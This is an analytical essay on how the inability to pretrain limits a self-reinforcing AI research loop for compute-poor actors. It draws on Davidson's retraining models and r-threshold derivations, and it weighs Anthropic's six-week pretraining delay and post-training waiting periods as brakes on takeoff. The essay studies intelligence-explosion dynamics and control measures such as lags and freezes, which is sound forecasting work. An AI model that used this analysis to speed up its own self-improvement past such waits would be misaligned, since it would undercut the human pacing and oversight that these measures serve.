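Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Nesov expects frontier runs to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, 15 times his 2026 figure. Even if efficiency improved tenfold a year, by the time an actor with 10²⁵ FLOP matched a 2026 model, leading labs would be doing runs 15 to 25 times larger than in 2026, with recipes at least as good. The actor would have fallen further behind the labs. To gain on them, it would need recipes they didn't have or a budget that grew faster than theirs.

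An export-limited actor is unlikely to get that growth from domestic chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large quantities, to narrow from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But it also expects Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives a lead in total compute of about 200 times in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

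Imports could change the budget much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers what would happen if the United States exported three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026. A fifth of those chips, used for training half the time, could do a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. A state that obtained them would move straight to the bottom row of the table of shares. At a threefold yearly gain, that move would otherwise take more than three years.

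## What missing or slow retraining does to self-reinforcing progress

The waiting times above leave out the effect of better AI on the speed of research. Because the researchers are AI systems, each improvement they can apply to themselves also helps them find the next one faster. An improvement that needs a new pretraining run doesn't have this effect until a model is trained with it. An actor that can't pretrain therefore misses out on both better AI now and the faster research it would have done.

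### How the loop works

People still direct most research on AI software, meaning everything except the chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen once AI systems could do all of this work. Better software would give a developer more and better AI researchers, who would improve the software further. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. If the feedback is stronger than these diminishing returns, progress gets faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, which Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion. They conclude from past data that the feedback would probably be stronger. The two main obstacles they name are the fixed amount of compute for experiments and the months it could take to train each new generation of AI.

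Let r be the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose r is 1.5, and AI researchers take a month to do as much research as everyone had done before them. They become 2^1.5, or 2.8, times as productive. Doubling the total again takes twice as much research, but at their new speed they finish it in 2 / 2.8 = 0.7 months. If r were 0.75, they would become 1.7 times as productive, and the next doubling would take 1.2 months. So progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

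*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first. Its model assumes that research labour can partly substitute for experimental compute, but the evidence described earlier was divided on this. The paper also warns that much of its input is guesswork.

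An early form of the loop may already be running at Anthropic. METR found a twofold speed-up there, but according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), this finding concerns how well models do "well specified tasks". According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. However, Anthropic can pretrain, so we can't infer from its experience what the loop would do for an actor that can't.

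### When every new model takes months to train

Tom Davidson's 2025 research note for Forethought estimates how much retraining would slow the loop. His central guess is that, without retraining, software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled.

Retraining adds a second step to each cycle. Suppose a company takes a year to find five doublings of training efficiency and three months to train a model that uses them. With that model, it can find the next five in six months. But to double the pace of the whole cycle, it must also halve the training time. It can do this by finding a sixth doubling, which lets it train an equally good model with half the compute. This sixth doubling shortens training but doesn't make the AI any smarter.

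Needing six doublings instead of five to double the pace of progress makes a modest difference. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If five doublings are enough to double the pace, each takes 13% less time than the one before, and the infinite series adds up to 7.7 months. With six, it adds up to 9.2 months, about 20% longer. Real software would reach some limit before completing either series. Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise be extremely fast. If one doubling were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the number needed to two, and the total would grow from 2 months to 3.4.

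Davidson also built a toy model, which gives much longer delays. In it, a developer has just used 10²⁹ FLOP to train an AI that fully automates AI research. In one version, the developer uses all its compute for research and every improvement takes effect immediately. In the other, it uses half for research and half for continual retraining. The table shows how many months pass before software becomes infinitely good in the model.

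| Doublings needed to double the pace | Improvements take effect at once | With retraining, after a 100-day first run | With retraining, after a 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | Not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

With three doublings, 5 months become 16 after a 100-day run and 10 after a 30-day run. The toy model gives longer delays because in it automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. New training then has little effect for the first two months or so, because it adds little to the 100 days already done. In the simpler analysis, developers have been shortening their runs for some time as research sped up. Which version fits better depends on how suddenly AI takes over the research.

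Two assumptions skew the retraining figures in opposite directions. Davidson left improvements in running costs and post-training out of the retraining case, and says they could allow very fast progress without a new run. The table therefore compares a world where no improvement needs new training with one where every improvement does, and a real lab would be somewhere in between. The toy model also assumes that new training adds to the old training, as if the developer could continue pretraining the same model indefinitely. A developer that had to start again from random weights might wait longer.

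### An actor that can never retrain

Davidson's developer always has the compute to retrain. We can extend the analysis to an actor that never does, using a simple derivation of our own. Suppose the actor can use only a share u of the doublings its researchers find. Each doubling of total research then gives it u × r usable doublings, and only these make its researchers more productive. Its progress therefore accelerates only if

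u × r > 1

We have to convert Davidson's figures to r before using them. When total research doubles, software doubles r times. The pace of progress doubles only r − 1 times, because the next doubling of total research takes twice as much research, which uses up one doubling of productivity. Doubling the pace therefore takes r / (r − 1) software doublings. Five doublings correspond to an r of 1.25, since 1.25 / 0.25 = 5.

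| Doublings needed to double the pace | r | Usable share needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | More than 80% |
| 3 | 1.5 | More than 67% |
| 2 | 2 | More than 50% |

The illustrative usable shares in the previous section's middle case, 25% to 40% for actors below the frontier, fall short of all three thresholds.

Nobody knows r, but we can estimate how likely it is to be high enough. *How quick and big* spreads its probability evenly over r's range on a logarithmic scale, so we can calculate this likelihood for any usable share. The next table shows the results, along with how much more productive the actor's AI researchers would become in a year if r were 1.25. For the productivity column, we assume the researchers would need two months at their starting speed to match all earlier research. We invented this figure, but it gives about the same eight months as the first row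 of Davidson's table.

| Usable share | u × r, if r is 1.25 | Growth in research productivity after a year | Chance that u × r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | Infinite after 8 months | 58% |
| 80% | 1 | 400-fold | 48% |
| 60% | 0.75 | 16-fold | 35% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 4-fold | 17% |
| 30% | 0.375 | 2.5-fold | 4% |

An actor below the threshold still makes progress, but less each year. With a usable share of 60%, it still makes a great deal. With a usable share of 30%, its researchers' productivity would grow 2.5-fold in the first year and 1.4-fold in the second.

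The closest published parallel that we know of is an aside in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It considers the possibility that algorithms would improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing, because some discoveries need large runs to show their value. That would halve r, which could very plausibly prevent an explosion. A usable share of 50% would also halve r. But applying both reductions in full would double-count, because many discoveries that need large runs are the same ones a compute-poor actor can't use.

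The article also explains why some obstacles slow the loop without stopping its acceleration. Developers now improve their training data partly by collecting the work of human experts. Once AI surpasses those experts, it will have to produce better data itself, which is harder. If this makes every step take 50% longer, steps of 10, 8 and 6 months become 15, 12 and 9, and each is still shorter than the last. By contrast, an actor that loses a share of every doubling falls further behind with each step. If it can use only 60% of each doubling, it has missed the equivalent of four doublings after ten, and eight after twenty.

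### Testing the assumptions

The derivation treats the usable share as fixed, but it could fall, for instance as the gains from faster kernels run out. *How quick and big* has r fall steadily as software approaches its limits, which it estimates are 20 to 53 doublings beyond full automation. The limit on usable improvements could be much closer. If only six usable doublings are left and u × r falls evenly from 1.2 to zero over them, it reaches 1 after the first doubling, and acceleration ends there.

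The actor's AI might also become worse at research as its methods moved away from familiar ones. Forethought points out that models understand the transformer well partly because they were trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. No such material would exist for methods the models invented themselves. A lab could generate it and include it in the next pretraining run, but an actor with little compute would have to teach its model through prompts or a shorter stage of training.

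If the actor's recipe discoveries eventually made it feasible to replace its base model, the usable share would rise and its handicap would stop growing. Under the last table's assumptions, and with half of all discoveries needing a new base model, the previous section's state with 50,000 Chinese chips would need about six years of its own research to reach that point. The firm with 1,000 chips would need more than a century, though other people's published recipes would presumably become available to it long before then.

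Ending the search for recipe discoveries may help less than one would expect. Suppose r is 1.25, and half of the actor's researchers work on usable improvements such as kernels, post-training and retrofits. These improvements provide 60% of all doublings, so each doubling of research on them gives 0.75 usable doublings of software. Moving everyone to this work would halve the time each step takes, but each doubling of research would still give only 0.75 doublings, so progress would continue to slow down over time.

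That calculation assumes that the usable fields keep producing discoveries at the same rate. It would be too pessimistic if a concentrated search found new kinds of usable discovery, such as a reliable way to put attention residuals into a finished model. We think this is quite possible, since none of the automated systems described earlier had searched for retrofits. The actor might therefore have the best chance of crossing the threshold by making recipe discoveries usable, rather than by finding more improvements that are already easy to apply.

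We have also assumed that the actor can't buy more compute. An actor with a strong model could sell the model's services and use the money to rent chips for a pretraining run. A single run could put the actor's accumulated recipe discoveries to use, but new ones would then start to accumulate. If the actor could afford a large run every year, the condition would no longer apply, and the actor would be closer to Davidson's developer, whose progress is slower but still accelerates. The actor could also use the extra chips to run more AI researchers and experiments, so its progress would no longer come from software alone.

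### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic chose to postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also wrote that stopping AI development altogether would be infeasible and undesirable. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. ABC News reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January.

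Anthropic's other research continued. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Amodei also announced a second measure. As Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The company describes this as an experiment. For legislation, Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimated the effects of these waits too, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, made similar estimates with the same group's model. (ASI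 stands for artificial superintelligence.)

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run postponed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
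| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

The pretraining delay sets progress back by about 6% of the delay's own length, while the 14-day wait sets it back by between one and nearly three times the length of the wait. This is mainly because the wait applies to every new model. Each generation starts helping with research later, so the next generation comes later too, and the delays build up. Lifland's estimates assume that companies keep the waiting period throughout the takeoff, the period of accelerating progress, and that the longer waiting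 period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

Even these waits don't stop research. Gould and Bostock explain that it continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Research can also continue during the pretraining delay, since Anthropic's existing models can keep making discoveries in December that the company can use in the run that starts in January. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) preferred restricting the use of new models to restricting their training, partly because delayed training creates a stock of unused algorithms.

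The actual effect of the pretraining delay could be even smaller. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have used the chips for post-training anyway. Another replies that someone would probably expose the company if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. His view is compatible with the AI Futures Project's estimate, since a company can lose a good part of its lead over a rival with little effect on when somebody reaches a dangerous capability.

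All of these figures come from models of a process nobody has observed, and small changes to such models can greatly alter their results. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the AI Futures Project's model in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether a good experimental result reflects something of real value. This change moved the forecast for AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. We would therefore rely on the finding that one delayed run matters much less than a repeated wait, but not on the difference between two days and three.

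### Why a short delay tells us little about never retraining

Multiplying the estimate of 2 to 3 days by the nearly nine six-week periods in a year gives 17 to 26 days, which understates how much progress an actor unable to pretrain loses each year. The estimate is low because Anthropic will do the run. For six weeks some of its discoveries have to wait, and then the company can use them together, with its full supply of chips. In our derivation, Anthropic's usable share falls briefly and then returns to 100%, and the company recovers most of what it missed. A compute-poor actor's discoveries keep waiting, and its researchers never get the better base model that would have helped them find more.

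Never retraining is better compared to a rule that permanently restricts which models can do research. elifland and romeo (2026) distinguish two such rules in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. Under a lag, a company can do AI research only with models that are, say, six months old, so the models doing its research keep improving but stay six months behind. Under a freeze, it can't do research with any model above a fixed level of capability. An actor that never retrains is in a milder version of a freeze. Its base model stays the same, but it can still improve that model through post-training and retrofits.

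How much milder depends on how far post-training can go. If it can produce a superhuman AI researcher without a better base model, as Larsen and colleagues think plausible, an actor could reach that level even with u × r below 1, because u × r determines only whether progress speeds up or slows down. The actor would then have extremely capable researchers but still need a new pretraining run to use many of their discoveries.
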